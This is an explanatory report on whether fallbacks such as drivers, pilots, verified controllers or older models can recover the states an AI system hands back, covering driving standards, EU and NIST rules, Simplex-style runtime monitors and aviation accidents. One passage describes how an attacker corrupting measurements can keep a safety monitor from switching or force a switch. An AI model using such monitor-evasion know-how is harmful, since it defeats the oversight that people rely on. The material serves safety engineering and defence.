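# Can human or legacy fallbacks recover the situations an AI system hands back?

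## What a fallback is and what oversight rules assume of it

A fallback is whatever takes over when an AI system stops, fails or is switched off. Engineers have built fallbacks into aircraft, power plants and chemical works for decades, and now build them into self-driving cars, medical software and programs that write and run code. Plans for keeping AI under control depend heavily on fallbacks, because the power to stop a system is much less useful if no person or other system can deal with the situation it leaves behind.

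SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, describes a car that drives itself in freeway traffic jams. When the car reaches a crash scene, which its designers didn't build it to handle, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person had no duty to watch the road and may have been reading. Now he or she has to look up, work out which lanes are clear and where the neighbouring cars are heading, and steer around the wreck. In the example, the person does this and drives on. The example doesn't show how often people succeed on real roads, and the same question applies to every other fallback. A fallback has to recover the situations that the AI system hands to it, which may be very different from the ones it handles on an ordinary day.

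The handback is the moment when an AI system gives up control, with or without warning. The handback state is the condition of the vehicle, plant, patient, account or codebase at that moment, for example a car's speed and its distance from a wreck ahead, or the half-finished edits of a programming agent that has hit an error it cannot fix. The same fallback can do well from one handback state and badly from another, so calling a fallback good or bad makes little sense without naming the states it will start from.

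A fallback can be a person, a rule-based system or an older model. The most familiar is a person, such as the driver who takes the wheel or the support worker who takes over a chat when a company's chatbot cannot help. A rule-based system follows fixed instructions and does not learn, like a routine that brakes a car to a halt when its driver does not respond. An older model is an earlier or simpler AI system kept in reserve, as when a translation app loses its internet connection and switches to a smaller model on the phone. In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft recommends switching to a person, a previous technology or a simpler version of the model when the main system's confidence falls below a set threshold. A person is slow to take over but can reason about situations nobody planned for. Fixed rules act at once, but only in the cases their authors foresaw. An older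 model can do much of the same work as the new one, but presumably has shortcomings that led to its replacement.

### Who takes over in an automated car

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The middle levels differ largely in who performs the fallback.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and supervises. The driver is the immediate fallback at all times and must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group. A pilot writing for Inner Airmanship reports that the automated steering in a Tesla Model 3 chimes and disengages where lanes merge or the lines are hard to see. The driver's mind then has to go from "0 to 60" just when the driving is tricky. The pilot finds this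 very different from choosing when to turn off an autopilot.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its limits, and the person need not supervise it but must be ready to respond to a request to take over. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after making that request. In one of SAE International's examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. Some Level 3 handbacks come without a request. When a tyre bursts, for example, the person is expected under the standard to feel that something is wrong. If the person never responds, a separate function of the vehicle may stop it in its current path.

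At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself and brings the vehicle to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. It might pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or switch to a spare computing module when the first one fails. The person inside is a passenger and can be asleep. The standard lets designers prevent the passenger from taking over, because a takeover could raise the risk of a crash.

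None of this obliges anyone to show that the fallback works. The standard is a voluntary vocabulary that imposes no requirements, and manufacturers decide the level of their own features. The levels also describe the role a design expects of each party, whatever that party does, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver. A Level 3 label therefore describes the planned handback but is not evidence of how it will go.

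In the standard, SAE International warns that driving and performing the fallback are distinct functions, and that being able to do one does not guarantee being able to do the other. The warning applies well beyond cars, and although SAE International makes it about machines, it seems just as true of people. A driver with twenty years' experience has spent almost none of that time taking over a moving car a few seconds from an obstacle.

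### What the law asks for

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and education, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, notice when it isn't working properly, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or something similar.

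That last phrase is the closest the article comes to a rule about the state in which a system hands back control. It suits a program that ranks job applications, which can stop safely, but works much less well for a system that is dangerous to halt or whose work someone must continue. The article also sets few requirements for the overseers' ability. It mentions "necessary competence, training and authority" only for the two people who must confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance.

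The Act treats backups even more lightly. Under *Article 15* in the European Commission's text, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Both steps are optional, so a provider can comply with no backup at all. *Recital 75*, in the Act's preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something anomalous happens, so here too the fallback the drafters had in mind is stopping the system.

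Article 14 requires that a means of stepping in exist, but Article 15 does not require that a backup exist. A strict regulator could read "effectively overseen" as requiring evidence that the overseers can step in and handle the situation. Neither article sets a test for this, though Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness, which could lead to a benchmark for backups.

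No one has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, which the Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

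These two articles do not apply to cars and aircraft. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts products under one list of EU safety legislation from most of the Act, and that list includes laws on motor vehicles and civil aviation.

For cars, the first global rules on automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, come closer to demanding proof. Manufacturers have to demonstrate safety through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But Japan's representative explained, in the forum's records on GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. How much a manufacturer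 must prove about the fallback will therefore depend on what argument it offers and what the authorities accept. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, objects in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that showing a vehicle can drive does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely, and it wants regulators to make the role of the "fallback user" clear.

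In the United States, the main general guidance is voluntary. *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists outcomes that organisations using AI should aim for. One, directly about fallbacks, is that an organisation has mechanisms, and people who understand their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. Others include considering workable alternatives without AI and planning for override and recovery.

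NIST does ask for proof in one place, where it says the organisation should demonstrate that the AI system "can fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and should measure response times to failures. That is evidence about how the AI system fails, but recovery also depends on the fallback. NIST also asks organisations to define and assess operators' proficiency "with AI system performance and trustworthiness". An operator could be very good at judging when the system is wrong and still be unable to do the job without it. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the privacy group EPIC, summarises NIST's suggested actions, which include metrics for the decision to bypass or deactivate a system. Those metrics cover when to switch, but not how the replacement then performs. NIST is now revising the framework.

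### Bainbridge's argument

Long before any of these rules, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) challenged the belief that a person can step in when automation fails. The five-page paper, on process plants with some examples from the flight deck, describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that includes taking over when something goes wrong.

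Taking over from automation requires manual control skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may have become a novice again. They then have to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or their own poor control. The plant is probably misbehaving and needs unusual actions at that point, so an operator whose skills have faded needs more skill than normal operation requires.

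Diagnosis also suffers, because people retrieve knowledge less easily when they rarely use it. They build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see what the plant was doing. An operator who must act immediately after a handback doesn't have that time. The automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so that the trend isn't apparent until it is beyond control.

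Watching more closely helps little. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.

Bainbridge still saw a role for human fallbacks in some situations. She thought a plant should shut itself down if doing so is simple and inexpensive. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and held that if nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When the time available falls between these extremes, operators can buy time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic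 simulator. Frequent alarms also give operators practice as they work, so a very reliable system that hardly ever needs help may require the most spending on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a positive case for keeping people, defending human variability as an indispensable asset without which few of the usual engineering remedies would work.

The paper's evidence is thin. It relies on a few earlier studies and much reasoning, and it reports only "some concern" that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their manual days, which later generations could not be expected to have. It does not measure how fast skills fade or how often takeovers fail. Still, the mechanism is not specific to chemical plants, and writers on AI have picked it up. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, from July 2026, applies it to the EU's rules, arguing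 that a law can guarantee that somebody is able to intervene but not that this person can still tell whether to. The article recommends that regulators require a demonstrated ability to override the system and that professionals practise regularly without it. Its main example is a hypothetical lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the instinct for noticing a missing clause.

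### What a recovery needs

Luck aside, a fallback can recover a situation only if all of the following hold in the same handback.

- A recoverable state: some course of action that avoids harm is still open to this particular fallback.
- Notice: the fallback learns that it is now in charge. Microsoft lists handover signals that are unclear, unnoticeable or late among the common pitfalls.
- Time: enough remains to understand the situation and act, which for a person takes far longer than grabbing the controls.
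- Skill: the fallback can carry out the right actions, including ones that normal operation never calls for.
- Correct diagnosis: it works out what has gone wrong. A driver who takes the wheel promptly and swerves away from the wrong hazard has met every condition above this one.
- Independence from the original fault: whatever disabled the AI system has not disabled the fallback too. Fog that blinds the main camera will blind a spare camera of the same type.
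- Capacity: enough people or machines are free. One remote operator can help one stranded car, and may be of no use to nine others that stop in the same minute.

Even if each of the seven conditions usually holds, all seven may hold together much less often. Suppose each held in 95% of handbacks. If they failed independently, all seven would hold in about 70% of handbacks (0.95 to the seventh power). If the failures never coincided, the figure would be 65%, and it would reach 95% only if they always coincided. Real failures surely cluster to some degree, since a driver who is short of time is also more likely to misread the scene. But all seven can't hold more often than the weakest condition does, so a test of one condition, such as how quickly drivers put their hands on the wheel, gives at best an upper limit on how often the fallback recovers.

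## Recoverable states and the moment to switch

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measuring it and adjusting its inputs, gives the first of the seven conditions an exact meaning. It defines a recoverable state and shows how early the fallback must take control for the system to still be in one. Much of the work concerns aircraft, cars and robots, where engineers wanted to use controllers too complex to verify and needed a simpler controller to fall back on.

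### Safe states and recoverable states

A state is the list of numbers that determine what a system can do next, such as a car's position and speed. The safe set contains all states in which no harm is yet occurring. For a car approaching a wall, it contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that this includes a car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour.

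The recoverable set is usually smaller than the safe set. It contains the states from which a given fallback can bring the system to a stable condition while keeping it in the safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit of T seconds to this definition. A state is recoverable if, with the fallback running from that state for T seconds, the system stays in the safe set throughout and ends in a region where the fallback can keep it for good. For a car, that might mean standing still on the shoulder. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so it might circle at a safe height instead.

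Every fallback has its own recoverable set. A rally driver, for example, can recover from skids that a learner can't. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve within the machine's physical limits, so no fallback can recover from a state outside it.

The monitor, the component that watches the system and decides when to switch, uses a further set of states called the quiet set. While the system's state stays inside this set, the monitor does not intervene and the AI system keeps control.

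The recoverable set lies inside the safe set by definition, because a recovery that starts outside the safe set starts after the harm has begun. The quiet set must lie inside the recoverable set, because the monitor acts only once the state has left the quiet set. If the quiet set extended beyond the recoverable set, the AI could take the system to a state the fallback can't recover from without triggering the monitor. There must also be a gap between the edge of the quiet set and the edge of the recoverable set, because the monitor checks at intervals and the system keeps moving between checks.

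Terms vary in this literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the outermost set the constraint set and use "safe" only for states that will stay harmless, so by their definition the car two feet from the wall isn't safe.

### A car braking for an obstacle

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at a constant 6 m/s² stops in v²/(2a) = 900/12 = 75 metres, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. At this speed, an automatic brake that acts at once can therefore recover any state in which a stationary obstacle is more than 75 metres ahead.

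If the fallback is a person who takes 2.72 seconds to first press the brake after the takeover request, the car covers 81.6 metres in that time at unchanged speed and needs about 157 metres in all. Measured response times vary a good deal.

If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the car is in a safe state from which the automatic brake can recover but the person can't. The automatic brake stops the car 25 metres short of the obstacle. The person brakes just as hard, but starts only 18 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 26 m/s. To stop in time, the person would have to start braking within 0.83 seconds.

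The car can brake gently while it waits for the person to take over. Braking at 2 m/s² reduces the total distance to about 124 metres, which enlarges the person's recoverable set but still isn't enough here. The car can also drive more slowly from the start. At 22 m/s (79 km/h), the person can stop within 100 metres. So if the car's sensors cannot detect an obstacle more than 100 metres ahead, and a person is the only fallback, the AI must never exceed 22 m/s, even on an empty road.

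### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design that builds these sets into a machine is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha explained the principle in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a doctoral thesis whose committee Sha chaired, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

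An advanced controller runs the system in normal operation. It may be a neural network, and engineers don't have to verify it. The fallback is a baseline controller that is simple enough for them to verify. A decision module monitors the system and applies the switching condition, the rule for when to pass control to the baseline controller.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, spell out one such rule. The decision module samples the system at a fixed interval and each time goes through these steps:

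1. Read the current state and the advanced controller's latest command.
2. Compute every state the system could reach under that command before the next sample.
3. Check that none of those states is unsafe, and that every state possible at the next sample is recoverable.
4. If both checks pass, leave the advanced controller in charge. Otherwise switch to the baseline controller.

A short proof shows that this works. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. Each time both checks pass, the system's state at the next sample is also recoverable. The first time a check fails, the baseline controller takes over immediately, while it can still recover the system. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain or replace the AI without verifying the safety mechanism again.

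In the braking example, suppose the decision module samples every 0.1 seconds and the AI can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before the next sample, the car could travel 3 metres and gain 0.3 m/s, which lengthens its braking distance to 76.5 metres. The module therefore has to switch to the automatic brake about 80 metres from the obstacle. If the person were the baseline controller, it would have to switch at about 162 metres.

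Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of margin in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*. They shrink the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one time step, and switch to the baseline controller when the state leaves the smaller set. They return control to the advanced controller only once the margin is several times larger, which stops the two from switching back and forth. They design the baseline controller to move towards safety as fast as possible, because a quicker fallback needs a narrower margin and lets the advanced controller stay in control for longer.

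The Boeing 777 is a real example of the principle, according to Sha (2008) in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Its normal flight control software was new and complex. Its secondary controller, which served as the fallback, used control laws that Boeing had written for the 747 and that by then had been in use for over 25 years. Sha argues that the 777, while flying on the new software, should stay within the envelope in which the old controller could keep it stable. The new software therefore can't use any capability it has outside that envelope, even when nothing is wrong.

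The fallback does not have to match the AI's abilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that use large AI models, keeps the Simplex design and requires only that the safe controller be able to maintain or recover safety. An automatic brake meets that standard even though it cannot steer the car to its destination.

### Late switches and weak fallbacks

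*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that the sets are easy to get wrong in practice. In its mobile phone network, a learned policy shifts load between cells, the areas that individual antennas serve, and a verified fallback takes over when the monitor trips. The paper is mainly about attackers who corrupt the monitor's measurements, but its set-up is relevant to any fallback.

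Al-Eryani calls it "a common error in applied runtime assurance" to treat the safe set as the recoverable set. A monitor built on that error waits until the state nears the edge of the safe set. By then the fallback may be unable to recover, even if the monitor works perfectly. In a car, such a monitor might trigger the brakes only 20 metres from an obstacle, when the car hasn't crashed but may be too close to stop.

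The safe and recoverable sets sometimes coincide. Al-Eryani measures how far each cell's load has strayed from its target, on a scale where 1 means overload. In one version of the model, an uncorrected deviation can grow by 8% per time step. At the edge of the safe set, it would grow from 1 to 1.08, so a fallback that can remove 0.08 per step can keep it from exceeding 1, and every safe state is recoverable. A fallback that can remove only 0.04 per step can't stop the deviation from growing once it passes 0.5, which is still well inside the safe set.

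Al-Eryani reports that a companion paper with U. Baroudi, listed as still in preparation, contains a worked case in which the fallback starts from a safe state and fails. The same point follows from the arithmetic alone.

Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the AI, meaning that it can push the system harder, on the grounds that it otherwise cannot undo what the AI did. This seems too strong as a general rule. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a car accelerates and brakes at the same maximum rate, and the brake still prevents every collision because the monitor switches early enough. A fallback with more authority can take over later, but any fallback needs enough authority to overcome the system's own drift towards harm. An operator who can pause a trading program but cannot sell what it has bought lacks this authority, because the market keeps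 moving.

Al-Eryani tested the limit in a simulated network where devices placed real extra load on one cell. The fallback kept the network in the safe set when the devices added 2.0 or fewer sessions per period, but not when they added 5.0. The monitor measured the true load and tripped correctly in both cases, so a test of the monitor alone would not have revealed the failure at 5.0.

The monitor also needs reliable information about the system's state. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, an attacker corrupted some measurements so that they fitted both a harmless state and a dangerous one. A monitor that used only the harmless state never switched, and the deviation reached 52.9. A monitor that switched as soon as any state consistent with the data crossed the threshold kept the deviation to 0.58. However, under this more cautious rule, an attacker who can create enough uncertainty about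 the state can force a switch to the fallback at will.

### Checking for a way back while the system runs

Engineers can compute a recoverable set in advance and store its boundary, or they can simulate the fallback from the system's current state to check whether it would succeed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the first approach needs little computing at run time but becomes intractable for complex systems, whereas simulating one recovery is usually manageable and adapts more easily when the surroundings change.

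Kim and colleagues compare three methods that simulate the fallback at run time.

Backup control barrier functions adjust the AI's commands without ever handing control to the fallback. A barrier function gives each state a score that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The method simulates the fallback from the current state and finds how close the resulting path comes to a violation. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the command nearest to the AI's that doesn't let this margin shrink too fast.

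Model predictive shielding simulates the AI acting for one more control interval, followed by the fallback. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in a stable region, the AI acts for that interval. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

A method called gatekeeper runs the same simulation for many possible switching times and looks for the longest time the AI could continue before a successful switch. The AI stays in control as long as gatekeeper finds a time longer than zero.

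The difference matters because the fallback may be about to become available. In one simulated test, a robot had to go down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a pocket in the side wall. With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating into the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass, and went on. The other test was a highway drive in which the AI's own lane was clear and the fallback was to change lanes.

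| | Hallway: AI's command unchanged | Hallway: reached goal | Highway: AI's command unchanged | Computing time per update, hallway / highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |

Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel cut its time to 1.3 ms in the hallway and 3.0 ms on the highway. These are averages over only five trials, in scenes that suit the method. Dimitra Panagou, a co-author of the paper, also helped develop gatekeeper. The ordering of gatekeeper and model predictive shielding has firmer support, because Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the AI in control in every state where model predictive shielding does.

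For unplanned handbacks, though, gatekeeper's advantage may be a drawback. Gatekeeper can accept a state from which the fallback would fail now but would succeed a few seconds later, once the AI has driven on. If the AI stops working or someone switches it off before then, the system is outside the recoverable set. A stored copy of the planned path could cover the gap if another component can follow it. Backup control barrier functions, when the model is right, keep the system in states from which the fallback could take over immediately. An off switch that works at any moment requires this stricter property, which means more interference with the AI.

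### Larger recoverable sets through learning

Designers can enlarge a recoverable set by giving the fallback more time to finish its manoeuvre, or by using a better fallback. A neural network might be much better than a fixed manoeuvre at finding escape routes, but it would be as hard to verify as the AI it backs up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that doesn't require the learned fallback to be right every time. The fallback proposes an escape path, and a monitor checks the path by simulation. The AI's next command goes through only if it leads to a state with a checked escape path. If the fallback later fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed the check. The guarantee therefore depends on the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues also cite an earlier design whose fallback was a neural network that approximated an optimal controller.

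Estimating the boundary of the set from data is riskier. An estimate that leaves out some recoverable states causes needless switches, while one that includes unrecoverable states makes the monitor switch too late. Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted measurement channels a monitor could tolerate, first from the true model of the network and then from a model fitted to its output. The fitted model was off by only about 0.14%, but it gave an answer of three channels when the correct answer was one. The calculation had counted tiny positive values that should have been zero. Setting a minimum size for such values corrected the error, so a monitor built on fitted models needs an explicit margin of this kind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) is about constructing sets of recoverable states at run time for Simplex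 systems with several candidate controllers.

### Limits of the theory

All of these guarantees hold for a model, and the real system may differ from it. On a wet road the car might brake at 3 m/s² instead of 6 and need 150 metres to stop. A monitor that assumed a dry road would switch at 80 metres, and the car would crash even though every component worked as designed. Hardware faults can also make the model wrong. Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware, but a burst tyre changes the braking distance just when the fallback has to brake. Errors also build up over a long simulated recovery.

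The usual reply is to plan for a range of conditions. The monitor simulates every path the system might plausibly take and switches if any of them leads to harm. This works if the range is wide enough, but it makes the monitor conservative. A car designed always to allow for a wet road would take control from its AI at 150 metres or more, even on dry days. Better sensing, such as measuring how slippery the road is, can narrow the range.

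Another obstacle is that the number of regions a computer must explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, as Yang and colleagues note. If each variable needs ten divisions, two variables give 100 regions and ten give 10 billion. Their method avoids some of this work by searching for a barrier certificate, a formula that separates recoverable from unrecoverable states. The search took 1.5 seconds for a car approaching a stop sign, modeled with two variables, position and speed. But *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that finding a suitable barrier function is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. It adds that a controller that eventually becomes stable is unsuitable for Simplex unless it does so in time.

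Simulating one recovery at a time handles the problem of size well. The highway car in Kim and colleagues' tests had eight variables, and two of the methods checked it in about three milliseconds. Both methods relied on a computer simulating the fallback, which would be much harder if the fallback were a driver who had been reading.

Many AI systems also work on things with no equations of motion, such as a codebase, a patient's treatment or a customer's account. Sha uses the example of sorting a list to show how a fallback can work in such cases. A fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slower one is known to be correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but never add, change or delete one. The component then checks that the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the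 slow program sorts the list.

This case has the same structure, although no physics is involved. Because the fast program can't destroy anything, every state it leaves behind is recoverable, and the timer and the final check act as the switching condition. The idea carries over to any task where designers can limit the AI to reversible actions and test its results easily. Editing a copy of a file comes close to meeting both conditions. The idea doesn't extend to sending emails or dosing patients, because those actions can't be undone, and it may take weeks to find out whether a treatment was right.

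Human fallbacks fit the theory least well. A verified controller has a definite recoverable set, but human responses vary from person to person and from day to day. If 2.72 seconds were the average response time, many drivers would take longer and would need more than 157 metres. For human fallbacks, the edge of the recoverable set is a band of states in which some people succeed and others fail, and finding that band requires measuring how people perform in those states.

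## How handed-back situations differ from ordinary ones

A test of a human fallback is only useful if it starts from the states that AI systems leave behind, which tend to be worse than a random sample of ordinary states. Automation can correct for a growing fault and disconnect only when it can correct no further. It can also bring a machine into states that a person working alone would never have reached. When a system handles the easy cases and hands back the rest, the fallback receives only the hard ones.

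Aviation accidents provide some of the clearest records of handed-back situations, because flight recorders show second by second what the automation was doing before the pilots took over. The automation was not AI, but an autopilot that holds a damaged aircraft level is doing much the same job as a car that steers itself against a crosswind or a slowly deflating tyre.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the automatic throttles reduced power on all four engines in light turbulence and then restored it, but the outer right engine did not respond. It stopped about a minute and a half later.

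With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could use only the movable panels on the wings, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank (sideways tilt) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
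| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

At 10:13:10 the autopilot was already using almost nine-tenths of the correction available to it. The aircraft was nearly level and its heading had barely changed. It was banked slightly left, though it would soon roll right. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble in the cockpit was the position of the control wheel, which the captain was not holding and did not normally check.

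He was watching the airspeed, which fell from 251 to 221 knots in about two minutes. The autopilot contributed to the loss of speed by steering against the dead engine without the rudder, which made the aircraft fly slightly sideways and added drag. He then disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, without realising how far the aircraft had rolled.

In the next 33 seconds the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet and rolled through almost a full circle. At one point its nose was 68° below the horizon. The captain was in cloud and thought his attitude indicators had failed. The NTSB found no evidence that they had and concluded that he was disoriented. Ten seconds after he took over, the control wheel was 59° to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon.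 Two people were seriously injured.

The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and each time the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and flew on. The captain had dealt with engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training. He and other crews could handle this fault. But when he took over from the autopilot, the aircraft was in a steep, accelerating roll at high altitude, and his airline's simulator programme did not teach recovery from unusual attitudes. The programmes of the major US airlines were similar.

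The NTSB named the captain's failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. These findings are compatible. An attentive pilot could have caught the growing bank to the right, because the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed it for the last 50 seconds. But nothing on the display gave the captain a reason to look during the two and a half minutes before that.

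This kind of handback is abrupt because disconnecting the automation can remove its whole correction at once. As long as the automation can apply enough wheel to cancel a fault, the aircraft flies as if nothing were wrong. If the fault needs 25° of wheel and the automation can apply at most 22.9°, only 2.1° is left uncorrected, so the aircraft drifts slowly. If the automation then disconnects and the wheel returns to centre, the full 25° is uncorrected, roughly twelve times as much. After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the wheel did return to centre within three or four seconds.

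### Comair 3272

The same thing happened much closer to the ground on 9 January 1997. A Comair Embraer EMB-120, a twin-propeller airliner, was in a left turn at 4,000 feet near Monroe, Michigan, when its autopilot disconnected. The plane rolled almost upside down and crashed, killing all 29 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Thin, Rough Ice Accumulation Causes Twin-turboprop Aircraft Upset* (1999).

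As the Comair aircraft descended from 7,000 feet, its wings probably gathered a thin, rough layer of ice that the pilots may not have been able to see. According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, the ice made the aircraft tend to roll left, so the autopilot had to apply more and more right-wing-down control to hold the intended left turn. A pilot flying by hand would have felt this as a growing force on the wheel. The pilots were making a series of descents, turns and speed changes with the autopilot engaged, and might not have noticed that the aircraft was flying worse and worse.

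The bank angle then exceeded the maximum the autopilot was allowed to command, and the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning gave the pilots little help because its designers had not accounted for ice making a wing stall sooner.

The NTSB found that the autopilot appeared to be working normally and disconnected as designed, so a more reliable autopilot would not have prevented this accident. Masking results from ordinary, successful correction. The board put most of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for inadequate certification standards and minimum speeds for icing. It also criticised the crew for flying at a low speed with the flaps retracted, and the airline for unclear guidance on minimum speeds.

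### Earlier warnings and smoother transfers

The most direct remedy is to show the person how much the automation is correcting. An alarm on the result, such as the bank angle, stays silent until the automation has reached its limit, but an alarm on the size of the correction sounds earlier. On the 747, an alarm set at half of the autopilot's 22.9° limit would have sounded by 10:13:10, while the aircraft was still almost level and 100 seconds before the captain took over.

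The NTSB thought that even a late warning, given when the bank first passed the autopilot's limit, might have helped the Comair crew avoid the upset. It went further for icing conditions, holding that pilots should disconnect the autopilot altogether so that they could feel what the ice was doing. These are the investigators' judgements about what would have happened, and they can't be tested. Flying by hand also takes attention that a crew may need for something else, as on China Airlines 006, where the captain was following the attempts to restart an engine.

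Designers can also make the automation disconnect earlier. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes a 2000 FAA directive for the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small twin-propeller aircraft. The directive required a device that disconnects the autopilot before it can trim the aircraft into a stall, so that the pilot takes over in time to prevent one. AIN, an aviation news outlet, asked why the FAA thought this important for the MU-2 but not for other types, including the one Comair was flying. In control theory terms, the directive moved the switching condition further inside the recoverable set. Disconnecting earlier also causes more handbacks, some in conditions the autopilot would have handled.

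Process engineers use a standard technique called bumpless transfer to remove the jump at the moment of transfer. Suppose an automatic controller has gradually opened a valve to 70% to make up for a leak, while the manual setting is still at 40% from last week. If an operator switched to manual, the valve would snap to 40%. Bumpless transfer prevents this by making the manual setting continuously follow the automatic one, so the valve stays at 70% when the operator takes over.

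The same technique works when one automatic controller replaces another. A common type of controller calculates its output as u = K·e + I, where e is the current error, K is a fixed multiplier and I is a running total built up from past errors. At the moment of transfer, the new controller sets I = u − K·e, using the old controller's last output as u. If the old output was 70, K is 2 and the error is 5, then I starts at 60 and the output stays at 70.

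The 747's training manual gave pilots a way to do this by hand. If an engine failed with the autopilot engaged, they were to add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. The rudder would by then be correcting for the failed engine in the autopilot's place, so disconnecting would change little.

However, bumpless transfer doesn't fix the underlying fault, in this case the leak. If the valve was already fully open, holding it open won't be enough. A transfer with no jolt also gives the person no physical sign that anything is wrong, so it works best with a display of how much correction the fallback has taken over.

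### The Boeing 737 MAX

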